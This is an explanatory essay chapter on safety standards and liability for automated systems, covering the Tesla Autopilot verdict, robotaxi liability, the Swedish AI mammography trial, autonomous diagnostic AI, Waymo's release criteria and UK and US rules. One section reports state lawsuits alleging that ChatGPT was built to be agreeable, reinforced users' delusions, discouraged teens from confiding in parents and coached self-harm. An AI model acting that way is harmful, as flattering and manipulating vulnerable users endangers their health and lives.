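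The largest recent US verdict on car automation involved driver assistance, which leaves a person responsible for driving. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was using Tesla's Autopilot, which helped with steering and speed, on a road in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His Model S went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026).

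In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 33 percent of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to McGee. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla.

The case shows how plaintiffs argue for a reasonable alternative design. According to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the plaintiffs identified three missing features: a restriction on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that drivers were paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

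The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supports Tesla's appeal, replies that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The Chamber adds that braking for obstacles outside the lane could make a car stop for imaginary dangers and cause rear-end crashes. This is a fair objection to the third feature but not to the first two, since blocking Autopilot on that road, for example, would not have caused false braking.

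In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis and emphasizes that the jury held McGee mainly responsible. But McGee's larger share of the fault does not settle the question, because punitive damages depend on Tesla's own conduct, and a company can act recklessly even if a driver was more at fault.

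Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, also asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce them to about $128 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation. U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending. A Florida bill that would have restricted such awards died in committee in March.

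The verdict is weak evidence of how a jury would treat a company whose driverless cars have a good record. Nobody on board a driverless taxi has to watch the road, so there would be no driver to hold two-thirds responsible, as the jury held McGee. Autopilot's safety benefit is also disputed. The Chamber calls Autopilot "safety-enhancing," but Koopman told Congress in 2023 that automated steering was a convenience, and that no independently checked data showed it made driving safer.

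Koopman and Widen explain how such a feature could pass a crude net safety test even if it made a company's own cars worse. New cars have automatic emergency braking, which prevents many crashes, so they compare well with the average car even if automated steering makes them somewhat more dangerous. They cite Noah Goodall's estimate that, after adjustments, early users of one automation feature crashed 11 percent more often with it on than with it off.

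### Whether lawsuits delay safer cars

The Chamber's main objection is that verdicts like this one deter companies from offering new safety technology. In the imaginary city, each year of delay leads to 40 more deaths, so a legal system that kept the machines off the road for two years to protect future victims would have to prevent 80 deaths to offset the delay.

A robotaxi company is liable for people its cars kill but earns nothing directly for the 55 people they save. Bryant Walker Smith expects manufacturers to bear "a bigger slice of a smaller pie" of crash costs, because they will owe money that drivers and their insurers used to pay. Marchant and Bazzi fear that large damage awards could drive safer cars off the market, as lawsuits were doing with vaccines before Congress intervened in 1986.

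The size of the effect depends mostly on punitive damages. Suppose people in the city travel 10 billion miles a year, and the company has to pay $10 million for each of 30 deaths. That is $300 million, or 3 cents a mile, which it could add to fares without losing many passengers. If each death also led to $200 million in punitive damages, the cost would rise by another 60 cents a mile. Many passengers might then go back to driving themselves.

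Liability also gives the company a reason to repair faults. If a fault kills six people a year, leaving it in place costs $60 million a year in compensation, so a $5 million repair quickly pays for itself. Without liability, the company would still worry about regulators and its reputation, but it could often save money by waiting. Marchant and Bazzi note that people have credited lawsuits with better-protected fuel tanks, stronger frames and the spread of airbags.

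Punitive damages can weaken that incentive if juries punish companies for studying risks. In 1999, a California jury ordered GM to pay $4.9 billion to people burned when a speeding drunk driver hit their car from behind. GM had rejected a safer fuel tank that would have cost $8.59 per vehicle, and the jury saw an old memo in which a GM engineer weighed such costs against deaths. A judge later reduced the award to about $1.2 billion. In experiments described by Marchant and Bazzi, mock jurors punished companies more severely if the companies had analyzed costs and benefits, so a company might avoid estimating how many people a known fault was likely to kill.

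Marchant and Bazzi suggest that concealing a problem, or failing to act on earlier warnings, may most often lead to punitive damages. If juries reserved them for such cases, a company could reduce its risk of paying them by investigating crashes and fixing the problems it found. Some states offer further protection. Arizona bars punitive damages for government-approved products, but this is of limited use for cars as long as NHTSA does not approve them before sale.

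There is little sign so far that ordinary liability has stopped driverless cars. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026 in the United States, where victims can sue and juries can award punitive damages. Fear of lawsuits may have kept smaller companies out of the market, but nobody can count them. The evidence supports limiting unpredictable punitive awards more than it supports protecting companies from paying the people their cars injure.

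A company's incentive to repair faults also depends on whether claims reach a public court. Koopman warned Congress that companies can force customers into private arbitration, which lowers the expected cost of each injury and keeps evidence of defects from the public. Robotaxi passengers may have agreed to arbitration when they installed the app, but pedestrians have not, so some of the most informative lawsuits may come from people who never chose to use the cars.

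## The same dispute over medical AI and chatbots

Analysts can only estimate the human baseline for a robotaxi fleet. Medical researchers can often measure it directly by randomly assigning patients to care with or without AI, as they have done for breast cancer screening. For general-purpose chatbots, people do not even agree on what to count.

### The Swedish screening trial

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could take over part of the work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to standard or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a program called Transpara sorted the mammograms for reading by one or two radiologists and highlighted suspicious areas.

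| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, according to Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Radiologists also did 44 percent fewer readings, with almost no increase in false alarms.

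Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some tumors would never have caused trouble. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which are cancers that screening does not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher.

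The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20 percent, so the result fell just inside their limit. It shows that AI-supported reading is not much worse on this outcome, but not that it is better. AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026) overstated the result by reporting that AI-supported reading reduced interval cancers. The German rule for cars, which requires a promise of less harm, would be harder to meet than the trial's standard.

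Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. The other 65 are probably a mixture of tumors that a later screening would have found, tumors that would never have caused harm, and chance. The types of tumor are somewhat reassuring, since 53 of the 76 were invasive and the rest included 12 more of the highest grade and no more of the lowest. But some women may have had unnecessary treatment, and neither they nor their doctors can tell which women did.

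Even a randomized trial measures only the net effect. The 11 fewer interval cancers could mean that the software prevented 11 and caused none, or prevented 40 and caused 29. Lin raises the same problem about the 55 people saved and the 15 newly killed.

In a paired study, radiologists and software read the same mammograms, so researchers can see which cancers each method missed. Driving doesn't allow this comparison, because nobody can send a human driver back through the same traffic. In one paired study, ScreenTrustCAD, a radiologist working with AI found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists did, and AI alone found 2 percent fewer, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The result for AI alone was statistically compatible with anything from 7 percent fewer to 4 percent more.

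Screening is also easier to justify to each person than automated driving, which puts pedestrians at risk as well as passengers. The women who risk a missed cancer are the same women who may benefit. Gommers and colleagues found that AI-supported screening caught a larger share of cancers at all ages and breast densities. The "equal measure" condition requires this kind of evidence by group.

### When a radiologist still signs

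Suppose one of the 82 women asks who is responsible for missing her cancer. She may have no case against anyone, since two radiologists working without AI also missed 93 cancers, and some tumors grow only after the screening. If someone was careless, the radiologist will usually have to answer for it. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* explains that most legal experts hold the human professional responsible for the final decision because they regard AI as a tool.

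This exposes the radiologist to more blame than before. Women in the AI group had about 1.15 readings each, compared with 2.07 in the other group, so most of their mammograms had only one human reader. That reader alone answers for the result, even though the software assigned the mammogram to a single reading.

Doctors may also have a legal reason to go along with the software. Saenz, Harned and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs*, discuss eight ways a doctor's use of AI could lead to a malpractice claim. Legal scholars expect the doctor to face liability in only two, when the doctor ignores correct advice that matches standard care or follows incorrect advice that departs from it. Mock jurors often excused the doctor in the second case. If real jurors do the same, doctors are legally safer agreeing with the software, which makes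 them a weaker check on it. Saenz and colleagues expect the law to become clear only once courts have decided such cases.

Contracts can shift responsibility in the same direction. Lunit sells breast-imaging software, though not the program used in MASAI. Customers who sign its *Vendor Master License and Services Agreement* (2026) agree that Lunit's products only assist clinicians and will not replace or overrule their judgment. Lunit promises to cover claims for injuries it causes, but caps its total liability to the customer at the previous 12 months' fees, and the cap apparently applies to those claims too. If a clinic paid $100,000 a year and lost $1 million over a missed cancer, it could recover at most $100,000 from Lunit, even if the software was at fault. The patient did not sign the contract, so she could still sue Lunit for the full amount. The contract is more useful for correcting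 faults, since it requires customers to report suspected incidents immediately and help Lunit investigate them.

Most people seem to accept that doctors should answer for errors involving AI. *Who Is Responsible and Liable*, from the American College of Radiology, cites a study in which 66 percent of the public and 57 percent of physicians held the physician responsible for such an error. Participants in the studies by Awad and colleagues likewise blamed the human more than the machine when both had made mistakes.

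### When the software reads alone

It makes less sense to blame a doctor who could not have checked the AI's answer. LumineticsCore, formerly called IDx-DR, examines images of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. According to *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, the system makes the diagnosis without human oversight, and staff need little training to operate it. Patients with signs of significant disease should see an eye specialist, and the others should be tested again in 12 months. The US Food and Drug Administration authorized the system in 2018.

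If the system wrongly tells a patient to come back in a year and he loses his sight, the family doctor who ordered the test probably could not have read the images any better. Michael Abramoff, who developed the system, argues in AMA's *4 essentials to develop a successful health care AI solution* that such doctors are outsourcing the decision, so the AI's creator should be liable for it. In *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, Abramoff, Tobey and Char make this liability part of the definition of autonomous AI, writing that the creator "assumes medical liability."

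Abramoff's company, Digital Diagnostics, has made the commitment publicly. In its *Committed to Ethical AI Healthcare*, he says the company accepts "full accountability including legal liability" for how its AI performs. The company's undated *Company Overview* repeats that it assumes liability. The American Medical Association (AMA) wants every developer of autonomous clinical AI to accept liability for misdiagnosis and carry suitable insurance.

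Because a public commitment is not a contract, how much a clinic could recover depends on its agreement with the company. Saenz and colleagues, who include Abramoff, note that AI makers may negotiate a limit on their total liability. The commitment also covers only the AI's performance. If the system correctly refers a patient to a specialist and the clinic forgets to book the appointment, the clinic should be held responsible.

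Still, the commitment removes much of the uncertainty about who pays. It resembles the proposal that someone accept "blank check" responsibility for a machine in advance, except that here the someone is a company. But payment alone doesn't correct the cause of an error, so regulators would still have to look for patterns in the missed diagnoses.

A newer AMA policy could make it less clear who is responsible when an autonomous tool fails. Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* reports that the policy requires these tools to work within a physician-led team and at the treating physician's direction. This oversight is valuable if the physician can recognize a wrong answer, but otherwise it may only give an injured patient's lawyer or the AI company another person to blame.

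### The lawsuits against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to commit suicide or hurt others, as Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. Arizona alleges that the chatbot sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents or friends. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that it then reinforced their delusions. Florida had sued in June, and dozens of private suits are under way.

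These are allegations. The states are suing under consumer protection laws, partly over whether OpenAI misled the public, so they do not need to prove that ChatGPT does more harm than good. If a company knowingly gave parents false assurances about safety, it could not excuse that by pointing to the number of children its product had helped with homework.

OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect." In August 2026 it introduced a version for teenagers with stronger safeguards and parental controls. It also told reporters that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that they spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average.

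The usage figures describe typical teenagers, not the unusual ones in the lawsuits. A teenager who used ChatGPT for algebra in the afternoon and talked to it about suicide at night would still count among the nine in ten.

The reply that no system can be perfect resembles the German Ethics Commission's exception for residual risks, but that exception covers only unavoidable risks. OpenAI's data suggest that many bad responses were avoidable. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that a model update had led to 65 percent fewer responses that fell short of its guidelines on suicide and self-harm. This does not show that OpenAI could have made the change much earlier, but a court could reasonably ask when it knew enough to do so.

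### A million users in crisis

OpenAI also estimated that, in a given week, about 0.15 percent of active ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two groups partly overlap. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) put the first group at over a million people. The second comes to about 560,000.

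These numbers are very uncertain because the conversations are rare and the detection system makes mistakes. Suppose the system flags 0.15 percent of 800 million users, or 1.2 million people. If it catches 80 percent of people who are planning suicide but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else, about 500,000 users are planning suicide. If it has no false alarms but misses half of the real cases, the number is 2.4 million. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can change its estimates significantly.

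More importantly, ChatGPT did not necessarily harm these people. Many would have been suicidal anyway, and some may have received good advice. The figure is closer to a fleet's mileage than to its crash count, because it measures how often the chatbot encounters dangerous situations, not how often it makes them worse.

To estimate that, an outsider would need to know how often ChatGPT responds badly to people in crisis. If it did so for 1 percent of the 1.2 million, 12,000 people a week would receive a harmful or inadequate response; at 0.1 percent, 1,200 would. OpenAI published the percentage reduction in bad responses but not the rate that remained. In a test of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, 9 percent of the new model's responses still fell short, but OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that error rates in such tests do not represent ordinary use.

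People disagree more about what counts as a bad chatbot response than about whether two cars have collided. When clinicians judged whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable, they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

### Applying the net safety test to a chatbot

A regulator who wanted to apply the net safety test would first need a comparison group. In MASAI, the software replaced a second radiologist for most women. A chatbot may replace a search engine, a tutor, a friend, a crisis line or nothing. Comparing users with people who don't use chatbots would be unreliable, because lonely people may use chatbots more. Users could then have a higher suicide rate even if chatbots prevented some suicides.

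A company could instead randomly assign different safeguards to different users. This would measure the effect of the safeguards, not of the whole chatbot, but regulators often have to decide about specific safeguards. It would be wrong to withhold a safeguard that experts already believe saves lives. An experiment is easier to defend when experts disagree, for example about whether the chatbot should end a conversation about suicide or keep the person talking.

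The regulator would also have to choose which outcome to measure. Deaths are the clearest, but they are rare. If 15 in 100,000 people die by suicide each year, an experiment would need to follow about 10 million people in each group for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent change. ChatGPT has enough users, but someone would have to link their accounts to death records, which raises serious privacy problems. Suicide attempts and hospital admissions for psychosis are more common but harder to count consistently. OpenAI's scores for ChatGPT's responses are easy to collect, but they are a poor substitute until someone shows that better scores lead to fewer deaths or injuries.

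Another problem is how to weigh different kinds of benefits and harms. If a chatbot prevented 300 suicides a year and contributed to 50, the regulator could compare deaths with deaths, as in the imaginary city. But most people use chatbots for tasks like homework, programming and writing. A regulator who counts those benefits has to decide how many hours of saved work outweigh a death. Scanlon, who argues that the technician in the transmitter room should not suffer for the viewers' enjoyment, might say that no number is enough.

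An ex ante contractualist could ask whether each user would accept the risk. Suppose a chatbot contributes to 80 deaths a year among 800 million users. The average annual risk is one in 10 million, which most people would accept for a useful tool. But if all 80 deaths were among 1.2 million vulnerable users, their risk would be one in 15,000. Help with programming would not justify that risk to someone who uses the chatbot only to talk about suicide, so the company would have to show that the chatbot also helps people in crisis.

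OpenAI would also have less excuse for treating the victims as unidentifiable. A robotaxi company usually cannot know which pedestrian its cars will hit, but OpenAI already tries to detect users in crisis and sends some sensitive conversations to safer models. Its detection is imperfect, but it can give extra protection to the people it flags without taking the chatbot away from everyone else. The fair comparison is therefore often between the chatbot with a safeguard and the chatbot without it.

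### What carries over from driving

The argument about shared software also applies to medical AI and chatbots, because a flaw in a screening program can affect every clinic that uses the same version, and a flaw in a chatbot can reach hundreds of millions of people. The duty to repair a known fault applies too, regardless of the system's overall record.

The idea of an operating domain applies to medical AI but not very well to chatbots. LumineticsCore screens for particular eye diseases, so researchers can test it on the kind of patients it will be used on. A general-purpose chatbot has only a partial boundary, created by age limits and special handling of sensitive conversations, and a user can go from asking about homework to discussing a delusion in the same conversation.

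Proving that a chatbot caused a death is also harder than proving that a car did. When a car hits a pedestrian, the collision is clearly what injured her, but a user who dies by suicide may have been in danger long before the first message, so a court has to decide whether the chatbot's replies made a difference. However, a saved transcript gives investigators an exact record of those replies, which is often more than they have after a crash.

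Investigators can examine a single chatbot failure well before anyone can calculate the net effect of chatbots. In breast cancer screening, it is easier to measure the net effect of AI than to assign responsibility for a particular missed tumor.

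## Criteria that combine both tests

A regulator who accepts both tests must decide what to do with a fleet that passes one and fails the other. One option is a weighted sum, which counts some harms more heavily than others and compares the totals. Another is to require a net reduction in harm and also set limits that apply however large the net reduction is. A third is to give the fleet a provisional permit and revoke it if certain incidents happen.

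### One fleet, three verdicts

Each criterion gives a different result for the fleet that made walking more dangerous. That fleet cuts the imaginary city's yearly deaths among people who travel mostly by car from 64 to 20, but raises deaths among people who travel mostly on foot from 36 to 40.

If the regulator counts each pedestrian death as two, human drivers score 136 and the machines 100, so the fleet may deploy. The result is the same for any weight below 11.

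A regulator who allows no group's risk to rise must refuse the same fleet because of the four extra pedestrian deaths.

A provisional permit would allow deployment for now, with the machines doing perhaps a tenth of the city's driving in the first year. The company would lose the permit if it hid a crash, missed a repair deadline, or had the same failure again after the repair. The city would save about four lives that year instead of 40, but reversing the decision would also do less harm. Suspending the small fleet for a month would lead to about a third of an extra death on average, compared with a little over three extra deaths for the full fleet.

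The choice of incidents matters a great deal. The small fleet would kill about six people a year, so a rule that revoked the permit after any death would probably end the trial within two months. Counting pedestrian deaths would be too slow. By the formula Kalra and Paddock used for test mileage, confirming that the small fleet had raised those deaths from 3.6 a year to 4 would take more than 150 years. Investigators could find the problem much sooner by examining how the cars behaved around pedestrians.

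Koopman rejects weighted sums because they let safety gains for one group offset losses for another. He asks whether a pedestrian's death should count twice or three times as much as a passenger's, and whether preventing one passenger's death would entitle a company to run some number of red lights. He prefers "satisficing," the economist Herbert Simon's term for choosing an option that is good enough on every requirement. Under this approach, a surplus on one requirement cannot make up for a shortfall on another, just as extra air does not make up for a lack of water for people in a sealed room.

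Someone still has to choose the numbers for limits of this kind. Koopman would forbid a "substantive" increase in risk to any group of road users. Pedestrian deaths in the city rise by 11 percent, so the fleet fails if "substantive" means more than 10 percent and passes if it means more than 15. But once the regulator has chosen the limit, larger safety gains for car travelers cannot justify exceeding it.

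### Koopman and Widen's six conditions

Koopman and Widen propose six conditions and would require a fleet to meet all of them.

Criteria that combine both tests start with a positive risk balance, measured against human drivers in similar cars and conditions. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest, so a mediocre fleet could look excellent by driving only on the safer types. A very large safety margin would make careful matching less necessary, but it would also hold the cars to a higher standard than a positive risk balance requires.

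The fleet also must not shift risk onto vulnerable or disadvantaged groups. Besides pedestrians and cyclists, Koopman and Widen mention road workers, children, people with disabilities and people with darker skin. The city's fleet fails this condition. Crash records would take many years to reveal a problem for small groups, so a regulator would have to rely on tests of whether the cars detect and avoid these people.

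Negligent driving must be vanishingly rare, and a good overall record does not excuse it. A company could try to satisfy this condition by blaming other drivers, so Koopman and Widen require the fleet to have both fewer at-fault crashes and fewer total crashes than human drivers. A fleet whose robotaxis brake too hard and keep getting hit from behind would fail the requirement on total crashes, even though it would meet the one on at-fault crashes.

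The company must also follow the industry's own safety standards, which US law does not require carmakers to follow. These standards require engineers to look for hazards systematically and reduce them, but do not prescribe a technology. Koopman and Widen want this mainly because nobody can measure a new fleet's death rate before launch, and sound engineering is a reason to believe the forecast of that rate. The argument is therefore strongest for a new company and weaker for one with hundreds of millions of miles on record, at least until that company changes its software substantially.

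Each specific hazard needs its own correction, however low the total harm. A fleet of self-driving cars that ran red lights would have to stop doing so even if it had cut deaths by three-quarters.

The last condition, ethics and equity, is the vaguest. It covers public crash reports, clear rules about who is responsible for a computer's negligence, and where companies test. Koopman and Widen worry about testing in poor neighborhoods, where injured residents may receive lower damages. They also oppose what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone," in which the nearest person takes the blame for a system's failure. After the Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, the test driver received probation. Prosecutors never charged the company, although federal investigators found profound deficiencies in its safety culture.

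Koopman and Widen concede that many of these ethical questions are still unresolved, so a regulator would need more specific rules before refusing a fleet on ethical grounds. None of the six conditions specifically requires the company to compensate the people it harms.

### When the conditions block a safer fleet

Each added condition is another that a fleet that saves lives could fail. If such a fleet has an independent 90 percent chance of meeting each of six conditions, it has only a 53 percent chance of meeting all six. In the city, 40 more people die for every year the fleet is refused.

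Koopman replies that the thresholds describe a reasonably good human driver, not a perfect one. Once a fleet meets them all, he sees "no reason to insist that perfect be the enemy of the good." This is true, but it does not help decide whether to deploy a fleet that misses one threshold and would save 40 lives a year in the meantime. He and Widen also think that companies that talk only about net harm will lose the public's trust and so damage the technology in the long run. That is a forecast, and past crashes have ruined a company without stopping the industry.

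A stronger reply depends on how long the repair takes. The company in the city could slow its cars near pedestrians, which would reduce total deaths from 60 to 54 a year. If this takes a month, refusing the faster fleet leads to about three extra deaths, which the slower fleet would offset in about seven months. If it takes three years, refusal leads to 120 extra deaths, which would take 20 years to offset. These figures exclude the pedestrians' complaint that the faster fleet was never in their interest. That complaint could justify some delay, but probably not three years.

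The consequence of failing to meet a condition should therefore vary. A regulator can reasonably refuse to license a fleet until the operator completes a quick repair, but license it with a deadline and a smaller operating domain if the repair is slow. Incomplete paperwork under a safety standard is a poor reason to withdraw a fleet with a long and excellent record.

### Unreasonable risk and total risk

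Automotive engineers usually define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. ISO 26262, a standard for preventing harm from malfunctions in vehicles, defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in context "according to valid societal moral concepts." *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) explains that in practice engineers list the hazards, estimate the risk of each, and reduce it until no single risk is unreasonable. The standard does not explicitly require them to add up the risks.

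A system can therefore meet this definition without a positive risk balance. If engineers found 300 hazards in the city's fleet and reduced each until it killed one person every two years, each might look tolerable, but together they would kill 150 people a year. A system can also have a positive risk balance and fail the definition, as the fleet that runs red lights does, because that risk is obviously unreasonable.

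UL 4600, a standard written for autonomous vehicles, comes closer to covering both tests. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer has to define an acceptable overall risk, and the standard strongly recommends adding up the separate risks, but it lets the developer decide what counts as acceptable.

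The UN and EU regulations link the two tests by defining unreasonable risk in comparison with a careful human driver. Nolte and colleagues point out that this leaves it unclear how to handle anything beyond net accident statistics. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) keeps the tests separate, proposing that a vehicle must meet both "global" limits on its overall risk and "scenario-based" limits for particular situations.

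### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo (2020) described its early method when its cars had driven only 74,000 miles without a human driver. The company judged its software on avoiding crashes, completing trips and obeying traffic rules. It compared predicted crash rates with those of a reasonably safe human driver and gave severe crashes the most weight. The company had no formula for combining the results, and managers relied on engineering judgment.

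Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out twelve criteria that Waymo applies before it approves a release.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, design limits and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attack could succeed, and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes a test for each safety requirement |
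| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to conflicts that others start, compared with a model driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crash rates by severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and delays to other traffic |
| Rules of the road | Violations per mile, or success rates per encounter |
| Vulnerable road users | Performance near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
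| High severity assessment | Performance in situations likely to cause serious injury |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve risks above "very low" on time |
| Field safety | New dangers found on the road, which may require suspending service |

Favarò and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, call the choice between overall statistics and single events a "false choice," and their criteria cover both. Predicted collision risk is a version of the net safety test, while risk management deals with faults one at a time. The criteria for impeded progress and traffic rules could also catch cases where a vehicle blocks an ambulance or illegally passes a school bus, which crash rates don't count.

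The decision resembles a weighted sum, except that people judge how much each criterion matters instead of applying fixed weights. An expert reports on each criterion, a committee of senior managers makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. No criterion automatically outranks the others, and one poor result seldom decides the outcome. A single event can still block a release or restrict cars already on the road, and Favarò and colleagues report that both have happened. The board can also limit a release to fewer miles, milder weather or certain cities and expand it gradually, much as a regulator could under a provisional permit.

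The main weakness of Waymo's criteria is that outsiders cannot check the result. Waymo did not publish its targets with the criteria, arguing that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. The independent reviewers in its process also work for the company. The criteria did not prevent the school bus failures, which began with software released in August 2025, three months after Waymo published the criteria.

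Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a system is ready. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, found that the hardest problem was deciding when there was enough evidence. Practitioners reported no generally effective solution.

### British and American rules

Section 2 of the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* combines the two kinds of standard. The transport secretary must write safety principles that aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that road safety in Great Britain is better than it would be without those vehicles.

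A fleet can achieve either aim without the other. The machines that kill 60 people a year would make the city's roads safer but fall short of careful drivers, who would kill 50. Machines that matched those drivers per mile but doubled the amount of traffic would leave the city with 100 deaths a year. Under the Act, the aims guide the principles, and the minister must have particular regard to those principles when assessing a vehicle. The Act does not make either aim a separate test for each vehicle.

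*Automated vehicles*, the consultation paper the government published in June 2026, contains ten draft principles, most of them about how a car behaves. The car should obey traffic law, respond to hazards early, cooperate with emergency services and stay within its operating domain. The government decided against a numerical target because early fleets will be too small to provide enough data, and crash figures arrive too late to help decide on authorisation.

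The government expects roads to become safer overall if automated cars drive like careful and competent drivers. This is plausible for familiar crashes, but it does not account for extra traffic or failures that no examiner thought to test. The transport secretary will have to report every year on how the fleet performs, which should show whether the expectation was right.

The draft protects particular groups less firmly than Koopman and Widen would. Under the draft, a car should avoid a "disproportionate" increase in risk to any group, but it is unclear whether four more pedestrian deaths would be disproportionate if 44 fewer car travelers died. The principles omit explaining failures and learning from incidents, which the government leaves to other parts of the system, including investigators and the regulator's enforcement powers.

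The United States plans to test behavior too. In July 2026, NHTSA's chief, Jonathan Morrison, announced that the agency was working on "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and tests to measure them. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), officials will first ask for comments and hope to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends. Morrison wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle complies. NHTSA is also removing requirements written for human drivers, such as the one for a manual brake pedal.

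A low crash rate would not excuse a car that failed a required test. This is stricter than Waymo's process, in which managers can weigh a weak result against strong ones. But a test covers only what its designers anticipated. Waymo's faulty software sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on, so it could have passed a test that checked only whether the car stopped.

### Launching before the evidence is complete

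Nobody can prove before launch that a self-driving car will have a low death rate. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) therefore proposes launching when the expected risk is acceptable, even if the estimate is very uncertain, provided the developer can be trusted to reduce the uncertainty afterwards. This criterion would not justify a launch that engineers expect to increase deaths at first.

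They illustrate the uncertainty with a developer who has recorded 100 million miles of driving and used the recordings in simulation. A dangerous event that happens once every 100 million miles has a 37 percent chance of being absent from those recordings. If there are 50 kinds of event this rare, about 18 will be missing, and the deployed fleet will encounter one of them every five or six million miles. If one in ten of these encounters kills someone, the missing events alone will cause 1.8 deaths per 100 million miles, more than the national rate of 1.20.

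Trust in the developer therefore has to rest on four things:

- Testing and simulation, as far as they are practicable.
- Rigorous engineering, which rules out bad practices such as training software on the data meant to test it.
- Feedback from the road, including near misses, with repairs made before deaths accumulate.
- A safety culture that does not accept a poor product at launch because a later update might fix it.

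If a fleet has 100 near misses for every death, engineers can learn about a fault from the near misses long before it appears in the fatality figures. The case for deployment then rests partly on investigating single failures, as well as on a forecast of safety.

Safety culture is the hardest part to check from outside. The public learned about Cruise's attitude toward regulators only after the company had lost its California permits. A regulator can make some parts of safety culture a condition of the permit, such as reporting near misses and meeting deadlines for repairs. That is safer than relying on public trust, which a company could also win by hiding its failures.

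### Compensation without proof of fault

A city could accept the machines for the 40 lives they save and compensate everyone they harm. One model is the fund for people injured by vaccines, which Congress created in 1986 in response to lawsuits. Claimants do not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the vaccine was defective, and a tax on vaccines pays for the awards.

A similar fund for the city's machines would have to cover all 60 deaths, not only the 15 new ones. At $10 million per death and 10 billion miles of travel a year, this would cost 6 cents a mile. Payments for injuries would add to that, but the fund would save much of the money that victims and companies now spend on lawyers and engineering experts.

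The fund would serve accountability in the sense of compensation, probably better than the courts. A cyclist with a broken wrist could collect without paying an expert to examine the software. Families would also receive money when everyone at the company had taken proper care, whereas fault-based law might give them nothing.

Like Germany's keeper liability, the fund would not provide an explanation of the failure. If it replaced lawsuits, the public could learn less, because courts can make companies hand over evidence. It also would not determine who was to blame, so a manager who ignored a warning would look the same as one who was unlucky.

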